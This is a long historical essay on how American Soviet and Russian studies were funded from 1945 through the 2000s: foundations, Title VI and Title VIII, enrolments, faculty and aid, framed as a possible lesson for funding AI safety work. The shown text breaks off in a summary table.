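# Soviet and Russian Studies after the Cold War: A Field That Lost Its Rationale, and What It Suggests about AI Safety

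## How Soviet studies was built and paid for, 1945–1991

Soviet studies was the academic study of the Soviet Union across history, politics, economics, sociology, language and literature. It was part of area studies, in which universities organise research and teaching around a world region and its languages instead of a single discipline. Writers often use two narrower words for the whole field. Sovietology, strictly, means the study of Soviet politics. Kremlinology means working out what the top leadership is doing from small signs, such as who gave which speech and who stood where at a parade. The historian David Engerman writes in *Knowing the Enemy*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, that most academic specialists would have rejected the label "Kremlinology".

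American foundations and the US government paid for much of Soviet studies after 1945, largely because the Soviet Union was an adversary. Support for the field rose, fell steeply and partly recovered while the Soviet Union still existed. The common account, that the money disappeared along with the adversary in 1991, does not explain these earlier changes. If that account is right, it is bad news for any field that patrons support because of one danger, which may include AI safety (technical research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems).

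### A network left over from the war

Soviet studies had very little to build on. Samuel Harper, one of the best-known American specialists between the wars, wrote in the 1920s that only "freaks and nuts" studied Russia, and he counted himself among them. Engerman tells this story in the ChinaTalk interview *Lessons from Cold War Sovietology + DC Meetup*. When Winston Churchill gave his Iron Curtain speech in March 1946, the US government employed about two dozen experts on the Soviet Union. Two years later, the new Central Intelligence Agency had thirty-eight Soviet analysts, twelve of whom spoke some Russian. Both counts come from Engerman's *How Philip Mosely helped Soviet Studies moderate American policy*, a portrait of the Columbia historian who did more than anyone else to connect universities with Washington.

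The Second World War gave Soviet studies a set of people who already knew one another. Political scientists and historians had staffed the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency, and anthropologists had worked there or at the Office of War Information. Other scholars had taught languages and regional courses to soldiers and sailors on dozens of campuses. Foundation officers and the staff of the Social Science Research Council and the American Council of Learned Societies worked behind the scenes on the same programmes, Engerman told Inside Higher Ed. By 1945 the professors, the officials and the people who gave away Rockefeller and Carnegie money had already worked together, and they thought they had done the job well (Engerman says "overconfident"). The OSS also provided a model for studying a region with several disciplines at once, since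 it had organised its work by region and not by subject.

Soviet studies began to take shape before the Cold War. In a talk at the Wilson Center, the researcher Kozliakov disputed the usual assumption that the OSS had directed the founding of Columbia's institute. He contended, from archive records, that Columbia professors and Rockefeller Foundation officials had been discussing a Russian programme long beforehand. Engerman, in a 2010 lecture recorded as the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, described the early mood as an "attitude of the Grand Alliance", in which American universities were eager to invite Soviet scholars over. The first patrons and plans therefore did not depend on seeing the Soviet Union as an enemy. That view emerged between 1945 and 1947, and the field then grew far beyond what wartime planners could have funded out of general curiosity about Russia.

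Columbia's Russian Institute opened in autumn 1946 with Rockefeller money, in a row of brownstones on 117th Street that a former director recalls in Chen (2020). Its founding director, Geroid Robinson, had run the OSS's analysis of the Soviet Union, and OSS veterans formed the core of its faculty. The founders' proposal to Rockefeller, quoted in Unlocking the Airwaves' *Columbia University. Russian Institute*, gave two goals, "the direct advancement of knowledge in the Russian field" and the training of American specialists who would go on to do "work of authority and influence" in it. Neither goal mentions a threat, but that shows little, since everyone involved could see who would want to hire the graduates. By Kozliakov's figures, nearly 170 students had passed through by 1953, and they went into government, journalism and universities.

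The idea for Harvard's Russian Research Center came more from the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, than from Harvard. In the spring of 1947 Carnegie proposed a programme with extra weight on psychology and anthropology, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Studying the Enigmas of the Soviet* (1959). The centre began work on February 1, 1948, under the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, who had chaired a wartime survey of Japanese morale. In The Harvard Crimson's *Kluckhohn Claims No "Propaganda' Strings Attached to Russian Study* (1947), Kluckhohn laughed off the suggestion that his new post made him a key government investigator, and said the centre would be "like any other program at Harvard". He also agreed that there were "a lot of informal contacts".

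Harvard's later account, the Davis Center's *History*, is more direct about why the center was founded. It says the founders hoped the social sciences would answer a "pressing national need to understand the Cold War adversary". That wording is retrospective, but the contrast with Columbia's proposal is still notable. Kluckhohn does not seem to have expected the rivalry to last. In The Harvard Crimson's *Where the Volga Meets the Charles*, Adam Ulam, a later director, recalled that at the first staff meeting in 1948 Kluckhohn advised his colleagues not to spend too much time on current problems, because the grant ran for five years and by then the United States and the Soviet Union should have settled everything between them. Ulam smiled as he told the story, so Kluckhohn may well have been joking.

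The patrons divided the work loosely. Rockefeller supported Columbia and other graduate programmes, while Carnegie funded work at Harvard. The Ford Foundation, much richer than either, set up scholarly exchanges with the Soviet Union a little later, with some funding from the State Department. Government agencies, including the Air Force, the Office of Naval Research and the CIA, bought research by contract. A Joint Committee on Slavic Studies, run by the two scholarly councils and chaired for a time by Mosely, did routine but necessary work: promoting library purchases, organising conferences and arguing with postal inspectors who kept seizing copies of *Pravda*.

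Hardly anyone in the field saw a conflict in this. One Columbia scholar held security clearances from nine federal agencies. Engerman went through thousands of documents in private papers and archives, and he reports in the SSRC essay that he found no early Sovietologist who was reluctant in principle to do government work, and many who were trying to get it.

### What the Air Force bought

Harvard's Refugee Interview Project is the best-documented case of scholars delivering something other than what their patron paid for. It began in 1950 under an Air Force contract worth almost $1 million, or about $8 million in 2008 money. American researchers could not get into the Soviet Union, so they interviewed Soviet citizens who had ended up in Germany and not gone home. The method came from what people then called behavioural science, a mixture of sociology, cultural anthropology and social psychology.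 Every researcher needed a security clearance before meeting an interviewee.

The Air Force, which sponsored the work, was divided over what it wanted. A group within it, and later some members of Congress, hoped for information that would help to choose bombing targets, and Kluckhohn fought with the intelligence officers who pressed for this. But the officers who ran the contract wanted first-rate academic sociology, Engerman told Inside Higher Ed, and that is more or less what they received. These officers shared the Harvard professors' idea of what was useful, so the professors did not trick the military into paying for research that only academics wanted.

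The researchers concluded that the Soviet Union was a stable industrial society whose citizens generally supported their government, took pride in its industrial and military strength, and liked its welfare provision. An American invader should not expect a welcome. This was awkward to tell the Air Force, where some officers wanted to roll back Soviet power in Eastern Europe by force. The finding carries some weight because the witnesses had refused to return to the Soviet Union and so were very unlikely to exaggerate its popularity. But Engerman thinks the researchers underplayed political repression, and that their picture of a stable society did harm later, when political scientists borrowed it as though it explained Soviet politics. The sociologist Daniel Bell warned against this in the 1950s, and in 1966 the political scientist Jerry Hough complained that colleagues had "replaced a theory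 of politics" with a theory of society.

In the summer of 1953 a few senators who wanted to cut the budget discovered the project. One called it "insane", and another complained that the government had paid for "just a lot of professor theories and all that stuff". The Air Force quietly dissolved the institute that had sponsored the work, and afterwards had little use for the many reports. The project was much more useful to scholars. They published a dozen or so specialised monographs and two widely read summaries, many of the junior researchers went on to prominent posts, and historians still use the interview transcripts. Harvard's centre was still operating more than half a century after the institute was dissolved.

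Engerman's other examples support the same conclusion. The political scientist Merle Fainsod had exclusive use of captured Communist Party files from the city of Smolensk, and in 1958 he published a book in which the party's control looked much weaker than it did on paper. Economists at RAND, a research corporation founded by the Air Force, developed methods for estimating Soviet output that the CIA adopted. President Eisenhower distrusted the estimates because he could not believe that central planning was outperforming a market economy. The sponsors of the early 1950s tolerated unwelcome results, but that tolerance might not have lasted, since the hearings of 1953 suggest that it depended on a few sympathetic officials keeping their jobs.

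### The 1958 Act and the spread of the field

Until the late 1950s, government research money for the field went almost exclusively to Harvard and Columbia. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Congress responded in 1958 with the National Defense Education Act. The Act is best known for science teaching, but Title VI, which covered foreign languages and area studies, changed the field more than any other measure.

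Under Title VI, the federal Office of Education made grants to area-studies centres at universities. Centres with these grants are now called National Resource Centers. Matching funds roughly doubled each grant, and the centres spent the money on graduate training, undergraduate teaching and community outreach. The Office also awarded Foreign Language and Area Studies (FLAS) fellowships to graduate students who were studying a language and the region where it is spoken. Berkeley, Wisconsin, Indiana and Michigan used this money to build the programmes that made the field national, as Engerman explained to ChinaTalk. University enrolments in foreign languages doubled between 1958 and 1962, in Spanish as well as Russian.

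Defense was the government's stated reason for funding the field through the National Defense Education Act, but this rationale put almost no limit on what recipients studied. Officials awarded money under Title VI of the act with little regard for the mix of disciplines or immediate relevance. Only one in six American participants in exchanges with the Soviet Union was a social scientist, and the rest were mostly historians and students of literature. In the early 1970s the State Department pressed for more work on contemporary subjects and failed to get it. This was partly because the Soviet Ministry of Higher Education decided which foreigners could see which sources, and it found scholars of Pushkin easier to admit than scholars of the Politburo. Engerman concludes that patrons seeking insight into leaders such as Brezhnev ended up supporting the study of writers such as Bulgakov.

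That looseness gave the field a breadth that no intelligence agency would have designed. It also meant that by the mid-1960s a large part of the field was doing work its funders had never quite asked for, and which was only distantly related to the national emergency that justified the funding.

### The first decline

Around 1967, the Ford Foundation became the first funder to turn away from international studies at American universities, partly to build up universities abroad and partly to pay for urban and African-American studies at home. Its grants for international studies fell from $48 million to $6 million in two years. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes used to give a toast about a made-up conversation in which Ford's president listed all the kinds of studies he supported and then asked whether Russian studies wasn't "a bit passé".

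Title VI budgets came under pressure in the same years, and other philanthropies also cut back. The understanding between professors and officials broke down too. Student protesters occupied administrative buildings and found papers that revealed secret government sponsorship of research. Project Camelot, an Army-backed plan for social science abroad, became a public scandal. Most of these affairs had nothing to do with Soviet studies, but a younger generation that opposed the Vietnam War drew general conclusions from them. The older men, who had both supervised dissertations and advised the CIA, did not understand the objections. When Mosely died in 1972, Secretary of State William Rogers praised him for drawing no line between government and academic work. Engerman observes that many academics would by then have taken this as an accusation.

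What officials wanted from scholars changed too. In the early 1950s military sponsors had hired them to do scholarship, but in the 1960s the sponsors' successors wanted results they could apply directly. Professors were also losing interest in area studies, for reasons that had little to do with money or Vietnam. Political scientists who worked on the Soviet Union increasingly regarded other political scientists as their colleagues, and cared less about what historians and linguists thought. One participant in the long argument over whether to put the discipline or the area first called it a choice between "rigor" and "mortis". When Inside Higher Ed asked Engerman about the government's part in the decline of area studies, he answered that one of the enemies "was us -- academics".

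Enrolments in Russian also fell during the 1970s, to less than half of their 1960s peak, according to a July 1983 memo by Jack Matlock, who handled Soviet affairs on the National Security Council staff. The memo is in a folder of White House papers, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *(Eastern Europe) EE Research & Training Act of 1983-USSR*. Matlock was arguing for money and had good reason to make the situation look bad. But a national committee of Russian teachers and scholars also reported in 1983 that Russian enrolments had "dropped more precipitously than those in any other major modern language", according to SRAS's *Survey of Enrollments in Russian Language Classes, 2021*. The committee had an interest in the matter too, but other language teachers could have checked its claim about relative decline.

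Matlock blamed a post-Vietnam turn inward among the young, the end of the 1958 Act's money just as the foundations pulled back, and hard-pressed universities that cut programmes they could no longer fill. Georgetown had just ended its doctoral programme in Soviet studies. Matlock did not list a smaller Soviet threat as a cause. Détente eased relations between Washington and Moscow in the early 1970s and may have made the subject feel less urgent, but it cannot explain Ford's decision, which came in about 1967, with the arms race in full swing.

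### Repair, and the making of Title VIII

Scholars and officials tried several remedies. George Kennan, the diplomat who had named the policy of containment, led the creation of the Kennan Institute in 1974, the first regional programme at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington. Some Sovietologists who consulted for the CIA suggested Agency funding. Others went to the Pentagon, which led to the creation of the National Council for Soviet and East European Research. Engerman dates the Council to the early 1970s, but the congressional bills that later named it as a recipient give 1978 as the year of its incorporation, which is probably the safer date for when it could start distributing money.

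The Council's founders had watched the older arrangement fall apart. The Defense Department supplied the money, but scholars from a dozen or so universities judged the applications without its input, and they backed projects on literature and culture as well as on politics and economics. Engerman says the point was, in essence, to "launder" Pentagon funds. Suspicion of the funding persisted, even among scholars with long ties to government. One of them wanted the individual grants to be especially generous, to make up for the "psychic cost" of working for the Defense Department.

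Some private funding returned in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Mellon Foundation gave Columbia's institute $600,000 for postdoctoral fellowships in March 1978, according to a grant record, Mellon Foundation's *Columbia University*. In 1982 Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, made a gift to the institute, which was named after him. Sources disagree on the amount. A newspaper note of the time, The Christian Science Monitor's *In short (3)*, gives $1 million, while a campus encyclopedia page, WikiCU's *Harriman Institute*, gives $10 million and calls it the largest gift in the university's history up to then. The *Monitor*'s editors wrote that academic study of the Soviet Union had "dangerously declined" at a time when relations between the two powers dominated American foreign policy.

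The federal government had started to take notice. President Carter's commission on foreign languages and international studies reported in 1979. In September 1982 Senators Richard Lugar and Joe Biden introduced a bill to put $50 million in a Treasury endowment and give the interest, four to five million dollars a year at the rates of the time, to the National Council, the Wilson Center and the board that ran the exchanges. According to the summary Lugar circulated with the bill, which is among the papers in CIA's *Funds for Soviet Studies* (1982), the country had less than two-thirds of the specialists on the Soviet bloc that it needed, although most government agencies faced no acute shortage of qualified people. The problem it described was a future one, since too few young scholars were entering the field to replace those about to retire. William Casey, the CIA's director, replied that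 he supported the proposal "wholeheartedly".

One of Casey's own analysts saw that paying for more training would not ensure jobs for graduates. In a March 1983 memo, CIA's *Meeting with SSCI Staff* (1983), he recommended that Congress also make sure aspiring specialists would find careers, in government or elsewhere.

On July 1, 1983, Alton Keel, an associate director of the White House budget office, objected that the State Department had never specified which experts or what research the country lacked, and that the department seemed to have more qualified applicants in East European studies than it needed. He also objected to the $50 million, which was not in the president's budget, and to the trust fund. He suggested that an annual grant programme under State's intelligence bureau might do the same job with much smaller first-year costs.

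Matlock defended the programme in his reply ten days later. Officials kept asking agencies whether they could still fill their vacancies, and the agencies kept answering yes. He thought this was the wrong question, because government hires so few young specialists that by the time it cannot find them, the university programmes that train them will already have collapsed, and rebuilding would take about ten years. He also argued that a democracy needs people outside government who know its adversary, to inform the public and to contradict officials who have all come to think alike. He defended the endowment because "erratic levels of annual funding would simply be a waste of money", and was willing to start at $20–25 million.

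Matlock got the programme and Keel got its form. In November 1983 Congress passed the Soviet-Eastern European Research and Training Act as Title VIII of a State Department authorisation law, with up to $5 million for fiscal 1984 and $5 million for 1985. In dollars per year this was about what the endowment would have yielded. The difference was that somebody now had to ask for the money, and somebody else had to vote for it, every year. The weakness showed at once. State had not put the programme in its 1984 budget request, so in its first year a law that Congress had passed to provide stable support provided nothing. The department did request $5 million for 1985. (Thirty years on, officials cut the programme off altogether, as The Moscow Times' *Key Russia Program Axed Amid US Government Cuts* (2013) reported.)

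Congress set out its reasons in a list of findings that remain in force, with the country names updated, in U.S. Code's *Research and Training for Eastern Europe*. Congress originally described "factual knowledge, independently verified" about the Soviet Union and Eastern European countries as "of the utmost importance for the national security of the United States", for pursuing national interests in foreign relations, and for "the prudent management of our domestic affairs". It found that such knowledge depended on "advanced research by highly trained and experienced specialists", who should be available in and out of government. It was therefore in the national interest to provide "a stable source of financial support" on a "long range unclassified basis". The money was to fund postdoctoral research, fellowships, seminars that brought officials and scholars together, and study in the region.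 A separate clause barred federal officials from directing what universities taught.

National security comes first in that list, and the bill's sponsors had argued for it almost entirely on those grounds. But in the findings, Congress tied the programme to a permanent need for knowledge of the region rather than to a particular level of danger. Congress had also set the Act to expire after ten years, but it repealed the expiry date in October 1991, two months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

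### When the decline began

In *Know Your Enemy*, Engerman argues that the field's decline started well before the Soviet Union fell. He says this even though he held a short research stay at the Kennan Institute on Title VIII money and judges Soviet studies a great success. Its scholars published more academic books on the country in the 1950s than Americans had in the previous half century. The Carnegie Corporation's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) gives the same dates, with interest growing through the 1950s and 1960s and then falling, though the corporation had less reason than most to publicize a decline.

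Engerman's case that the field declined is good but incomplete if decline means a loss of money. Funding fell sharply in the 1970s, then recovered enough that a sceptic could fairly call it just a bad decade. By 1985 the field had a Pentagon-funded council, a Washington institute, a renamed and richer Columbia centre, and its own funding law, Title VIII. But the recovery was small compared with the loss. Ford alone had taken $42 million out of international studies, and Title VIII put in $5 million. The comparison is rough because Ford's figure covers every region of the world. Prices had also more than doubled in between, so the $5 million was worth even less.

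Engerman's case is much stronger if what declined was the founders' way of working. The field never recovered the arrangement in which one person could teach undergraduates, write for scholars and advise the Pentagon, and see it all as one job. In the 1970s and 1980s some specialists moved into think tanks and punditry and relied less and less on academic research, while many of those who stayed in universities watched with what Engerman calls "disdain and dismay". Engerman told an audience at the Wilson Center that by the time Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the field was analytically ready for him but too busy with internal bickering to make use of it. The SAIS Observer's *Sino Is the New Soviet* (2025) quotes a comparison with trench warfare, "generating heavy casualties but little progress". The field had already been dividing for twenty years when the better-known quarrel began over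 whether specialists should have foreseen the Soviet collapse.

According to Engerman, the founders also insisted that Russia mattered as a "world civilization" and not only as an opponent. They acted on this by hiring historians and literary scholars, buying novels for the libraries along with the economic statistics, and letting the exchanges fill up with people who wanted to read Pushkin. If the patrons had funded the field for this reason, a change in Soviet behaviour would not have affected it, but there is little sign that they did. When the field needed rescuing in 1982 and 1983, its friends in Washington told Congress that the country was short of analysts to study its principal adversary. Even Matlock, who took the broadest view of anyone in the record, wanted Americans to study the Soviet Union closely because it would teach them "the need for firmness".

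## What fell after 1991 and what did not

Student numbers fell quickly after December 1991. Federal grants to American universities and scholars held up for most of the next two decades, although inflation cut the value of one of the two main programmes by more than half. Teaching posts seem to have declined slowly, through retirements that were already predictable in 1990. American spending inside the former Soviet Union rose from almost nothing to more than a billion dollars a year, but very little of it reached American scholars. If fear of the Soviet Union had sustained the field's funding, most of the field's resources should have shrunk soon after 1991.

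### Students

The Modern Language Association has counted language enrolments at American colleges every few years since 1958. Enrolments in Russian peaked at nearly 44,500 in 1990 and fell about 44 percent, to below 25,000, by 1995, according to a summary in The Conversation. Its author, a professor of Spanish and Portuguese, attributes the decline to the Soviet collapse.

The number of school pupils taking Russian fell in almost exactly the same proportion. *A New Trend in Pre-College and College Enrollments* (Schillinger, 2009) reports that more than 400 schools with nearly 18,000 pupils answered a teachers' census of Russian programmes in 1989–90, and 300 schools with 10,000 pupils answered in 1996. In 2008 only 106 schools answered, but they had nearly 10,000 pupils, more than 1,000 of them at a single technical high school on Staten Island. Schillinger, who chaired the committee that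 ran the census, knew of 208 programmes that had closed in the previous decade and 11 that had opened in the last two years. Twenty-two states no longer had any Russian programmes. Pupil numbers had therefore stopped falling by the mid-1990s, but the number of schools teaching Russian kept falling for another decade.

Measuring from 1990 makes the drop in college Russian enrollment look worse than it was. Dorothy Atkinson, in her chapter on the field in the National Council of Area Studies Associations' *Prospects for Faculty in Area Studies* (1991), reports that about 40,000 students were taking Russian at the start of the 1970s and fewer than 24,000 at the start of the 1980s, when more were taking Latin. (This is a smaller fall than Matlock described to the White House in 1983.) Russian enrollment in 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, was therefore about the same as it had been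 around 1980, when Soviet troops were in Afghanistan.

Most of what disappeared after 1990 had been gained in a boom that lasted less than ten years. Atkinson credits the boom to better funding and a surge of public interest during Gorbachev's reforms, which the East European revolutions of 1989 "markedly accelerated". Fear does not explain the boom very well, because more Americans studied Russian in 1990 than in any other year of the census, when the Soviet Union frightened them less than it had for decades.

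Alarm can also raise enrolments. After Sputnik, Russian enrolments doubled in three years, from roughly 16,000 in 1958 to over 32,700 in 1961. Arabic enrolments rose from 5,505 in 1998 to more than 10,500 in 2002, a year after the September 11 attacks, and to just under 35,000 in 2009. Students seem to respond to the news, whether it is frightening or hopeful, and in the mid-1990s there was less of either kind about Russia. They had not lost interest in languages generally. Total language enrolments were roughly 1.2 million in both 1970 and 1998, while Russian lost around two-fifths of its students over that period.

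The decline slowed sharply after 1995. Colleges had 20,353 students of Russian in 2016, fewer than 5,000 below the 1995 figure. In 2008 Schillinger thought he saw a revival. Over 40 of the 66 college programmes that replied to him reported more beginners than before, and at Ohio State the number had risen from 94 to 145 in two years. But programmes that were growing may have been more likely to reply.

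American universities awarded 715 degrees in Russian language and literature in 1971, 593 in 1991 and 340 in 2011. Kenneth Yalowitz, a former ambassador, and Matthew Rojansky, then director of the Kennan Institute, quote these government figures in *The Slow Death of Russian and Eurasian Studies* (The National Interest, 2014). About a third of the forty-year fall had happened by 1991. But the figures leave out the years in between. A student who began Russian in autumn 1990, when classes were crowded, would have graduated in about 1994, so the annual number probably rose for a few years after 1991 and then dropped more steeply than the figures suggest.

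### Federal money for centres and research

Title VI grants to area-studies centres rose after the Soviet collapse. *Sources and data for "Crippling International Education"* (Kurzman 2013) lists the programme's spending on centres for all world regions, which averaged $11.4 million a year in 1988–90, $16.6 million in 1991–93 and $18.9 million in 1994–95. Converted to 2013 dollars with the federal price index for grants that Kurzman also lists, these averages are about $24 million, $31 million and $33 million.

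A deeper cut in this budget line had come twenty years earlier. Government spending on centres fell from $6.4 million in 1969 to $3.3 million in 1971, or from $49 million to $22 million in 2013 dollars. Atkinson attributes the slump of those years partly to a federal programme that was never funded. After Congress passed an International Education Act in 1966, the Ford Foundation, which was also having financial trouble, pulled back partly because it expected the new programme to take over, but Congress never appropriated the money. Atkinson also lists the period's arms-control agreements, which made the Soviet threat seem less imminent, so she would not rule out the common account altogether. But she lists them alongside Vietnam, civil rights, the oil crisis and a bad decade for university budgets.

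Russia's share of Title VI did not collapse as the total grew. Atkinson lists 15 government-funded centres on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in 1988–91. *National Resource Center Funding FY 1997-99*, the Education Department's record, also shows 15 for Russia and Eastern Europe, which shared $2.63 million in fiscal 1997. No other region received as much that year, nearly six years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist. In 1998, Latin America received $760 more than Russia and Eastern Europe.

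Duke, Iowa, Ohio State, Stanford and Wisconsin had replaced Emory, Pennsylvania, Virginia, Yale and a joint centre of UCLA and RAND among the 15. In fiscal 2000 there were again 15 centres, which shared $2.80 million, and students of the region received another $2.16 million in FLAS fellowships, according to the US Department of Education's *FY 2000 National Resource Centers and Foreign Language and Area Studies Fellowships* (2000). The number of centres had hardly changed a quarter of a century later, when the government cancelled the grants of 13 of them (Magdó, *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES*, 2026).

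How the department awarded the money probably explains much of this. It chose centres in periodic national competitions with uniform criteria, and it paid the winners similar amounts. In 1997 every centre received between $126,000 and $226,000, whether it studied Russia, Canada or the Pacific Islands. A university with a strong Slavic library and a dozen language teachers could keep winning however little threat Russia posed. Congress had created Title VI in a panic about Soviet science, but by the 1990s little in the way the programme awarded money depended on the danger from any one country.

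The programme's funding grew again after September 2001, from $23.0 million in fiscal 2001 to $30.0 million in 2003. The 2003 figure was about $42 million in 2013 dollars, the highest since 1969 among the years Kurzman gives. The timing suggests that Congress was thinking of other parts of the world.

Title VIII, which paid for the research itself, did worse, though it survived these years. Congress set aside $5 million for it in 1985, and it had the same amount in 2008. *Multi-year Data Set for Title VIII Participant Organizations* (Huber, 2009) reports that annual funding ranged from $3.6 million to $10 million over the programme's first 25 years. Huber was then president of the renamed National Council for Soviet and East European Research. Inside Higher Ed gives an average of about $4.5 million for the early 2000s.

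By Kurzman's price index, $5 million in 2008 bought less than half of what it had bought in 1985. Congress would have had to provide about $11 million to keep pace with inflation, more than it gave in the programme's best year. Because the cut came through inflation, nobody had to vote for it or defend it. The endowment that Matlock wanted in 1983 would not obviously have done better, since its sponsors had calculated its income using the very high interest rates of 1982.

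The money also had to cover more countries. Huber collected results for 2004 to 2008 from the organisations that awarded the grants. Leaving aside a summer research laboratory at the University of Illinois, which worked differently, they made 242 grants for work on Russia and 296 for work on other countries in the region. They also received more applications for the other countries, 1,235 compared with 957 for Russia. Humanists received 332 grants and social scientists 301, a balance similar to the one Engerman describes for the Cold War. The Soviet collapse had also given scholars access that no American patron could have bought before 1991. Of the 159 grants for Russia that the organisations classified by place, 70 were for work outside Moscow and St Petersburg.

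About three in four applications failed, which suggests that in the 2000s the field lacked money more than it lacked people who wanted to do research. Scholars often apply for several grants at once, though, so the number who got no funding must be lower than the number of failed applications. But applicants to the Illinois laboratory fell from 141 in 2004 to 83 in 2008, and its staff wondered whether fewer scholars were working on the region because funders had moved on to other regions.

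### Teaching posts

In the summer of 1991 the field's scholarly association feared a coming shortage of professors. The association was then called the American Association for the Advancement of Slavic Studies (AAASS) and is now the Association for Slavic, East European, and Eurasian Studies (ASEEES). Its membership had doubled to about 4,000 since the early 1980s, and its directory listed about 2,800 faculty at some 300 institutions. Programmes, posts, courses and graduate enrolments were all growing. Atkinson, writing that July, thought American interest in the region was "likely to remain high in the foreseeable future".

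Her concern was the professors' age. Universities had hired few specialists between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, so the field was short of people in their forties. About 46 percent of the association's faculty members and 56 percent of those at the Title VI centres were over 49, compared with just under 40 percent across the humanities and social sciences. She expected more than 2,000 people to leave the field during the 1990s and about 1,300 new PhDs to enter it, making it roughly 700 people short by 2000.

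The source of the 2,000 figure is unclear. By Atkinson's own exit rates, which allow for death, retirement and resignation, about 43 percent of faculty would leave by the end of the decade. Out of 2,800 people, that is about 1,200, slightly fewer than the newcomers she expected. The field was therefore heading for rough balance on those numbers even if student numbers had held up, and they were about to fall.

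Her more useful finding was that universities often did not replace a specialist who retired with another. In the autumn of 1990 the association wrote to its faculty members aged 55 and over, and almost two-thirds replied. Of those who had already retired, only 57 percent said that their university had appointed another specialist on the region. Of those who had not yet retired, 61 percent expected a successor in the field and 23 percent were sure there would be none. The posts belonged to departments of history, economics or political science, which could fill them with whomever they liked. At that rate of replacement, retirements and resignations would have removed around 500 of the 2,800 posts by 2000, not counting any new ones. Russian classes were fuller than ever in the year of the survey, and universities had little reason to replace more specialists once the classes emptied.

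Economics was the subject most at risk. All the economists who answered and had not yet retired planned to do so by 2000, 73 percent of them by 1995. Only 3 percent of the field's graduate students were specialising in economics. Atkinson found that surprising, given the attention the region's economic transformation was attracting.

Specialists' accounts of the next two decades are consistent with a gradual decline in the field. *Decline in US Expertise on Russia*, Park's review of the press debate after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, cites the *New York Times* reporter Jason Horowitz, who wrote that after the Soviet breakup "the national security enthusiasts melted away". Horowitz reported that universities had become less interested in training Russia scholars and that the upper levels of government used fewer experts. Michael McFaul, who had just stepped down as ambassador to Moscow,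 and Angela Stent of Georgetown both said that universities were hiring and training fewer specialists. They spoke just after Title VIII had lost its funding, and Park, as executive director of ASEEES, was campaigning to restore the funding. But an ASEEES assessment of the field, excerpted in History News Network's *Russian studies in crisis*, also found fewer job opportunities for graduates in history and Slavic studies.

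Stephen Hanson, the association's president in 2014, was more cheerful about the 1990s. He told the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that waning interest had forced people like him to be inventive, and that the field had done better than anyone expected because federal support had continued for twenty years. His career shows how the programmes fitted together. A FLAS fellowship paid for his first trip to Leningrad, and a Title VIII grant helped him finish his first book. Later he ran a centre at the University of Washington that held a Title VI grant. But between the fellowship and the book grant he needed a university teaching post, which no federal programme guaranteed.

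The association took a long time to decide on its new purpose. Suny and Gorenburg (2006) wrote in *Where Are We Going?* that it was at a crossroads and had been stuck there "for some time". Fifteen years after the Soviet Union dissolved, the association was still printing members' comments in its newsletter on whether to change its name.

### Money spent in the region

In 1991 the American government's worry about Moscow shifted to what might happen to nuclear weapons in a country that was breaking up. Late that year Congress voted money to help the Soviet Union dismantle them, in legislation named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Lugar had earlier introduced the bill for Title VIII. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Assistance to the Former Soviet Union 1991-2001*, the resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme had $188 million in fiscal 1992 and $461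 million in 2000. The United States was spending far more on this danger in a single year than it had spent on Title VIII in that programme's whole life, but securing warheads takes engineers and equipment and does not require many historians.

Economic and technical aid was even larger. The United States gave the Soviet Union $10 million in such grants in fiscal 1991. The main aid account for its successor states received $230 million in 1992 and $2.16 billion in 1994, most of it from one special appropriation. After that it stayed between $625 million and $850 million a year until 2002. Including weapons dismantlement, the total over eleven fiscal years was about $12.9 billion.

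Support for American study of the region was tiny by comparison. In fiscal 2000 the Title VI centres, the FLAS fellowships and Title VIII together provided around $9.5 million, while the two assistance programmes provided $1.3 billion, well over $100 for every dollar that went to the scholars. Some of the aid must have paid the salaries of Americans trained in the field, and Atkinson had expected new kinds of jobs to draw young PhDs away from universities. But the aid paid them to run programmes and did not train anyone to replace them.

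Bad relations with Moscow had helped Soviet studies in Washington, but they hurt foreign aid. Congress cut aid in 1994 and 1995 after a disappointing Russian election and the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, though the American budget deficit also played a part. Russia's allocation fell from $344 million in fiscal 1995 to $95 million in 1997, while Ukraine's rose from $183 million to $225 million. In 2001, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $5 million for Title VIII in its report on the foreign aid bill, in the same list as $3.5 million for Russian orphans. The law still described research on the region as a matter of national security, but the senators were treating it as a minor item in an aid budget that was likely to shrink when relations got worse.

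Exchanges also shifted toward bringing people to the United States. The federal Open World programme, which began in 1999, brought thousands of Russians, Ukrainians and others on study trips and cost $14 million a year before later cuts, according to The National Interest. That was more than the government spent on all three programmes for American scholars and students of the region.

The International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX), which had run scholarly exchanges with the Soviet Union, adapted by expanding into other work. By 2009 it had 500 staff and an annual portfolio of $50 million, and worked on education, independent media and civil society in more than 100 countries. It still gave Title VIII grants to American researchers, but only 316 in the five years to 2008. IREX was a success as an organisation, but its size was a poor measure of the health of Soviet studies because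 it no longer depended on the field.

Foundation money also continued, and for a while it was generous. Yalowitz and Rojansky report that the MacArthur Foundation gave $179 million "in and on Russia" from 1991 to 2011. They put the average at $7–8 million a year, but that total works out to about $8.5 million a year over twenty-one years, or about $9 million over twenty. On either count, MacArthur alone spent more than Title VIII usually did. The Ford Foundation spent $106 million on Russian programmes from 2000 to 2009, or $10.6 million a year, and the Carnegie Corporation's spending held steady. Ford ended its operations in Russia in 2009, and MacArthur halved its grants from 2011.

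It is unclear how much of this money reached American scholars. "In and on Russia" covers Russian universities and civic groups as well as the Americans who studied them, and MacArthur had a programme for higher education. A foundation officer in 2005 could truthfully have said that support for Russia was strong while a new PhD in Russian history could not find a job, because foundation grants were separate from the money for academic jobs.

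The table gives each indicator's peak and its lowest level between 1991 and 2011, before or just as the later cuts began. Amounts are for fiscal years and are not adjusted for inflation, except where the table gives 2013 dollars.

| Indicator | Peak | Low, 1991–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian enrolments at US colleges | nearly 44,500 (1990) | under 25,000 (1995) |
| School pupils taking Russian, in the teachers' census | nearly 18,000 (1989–90) | about 10,000 (1996 and 2008) |
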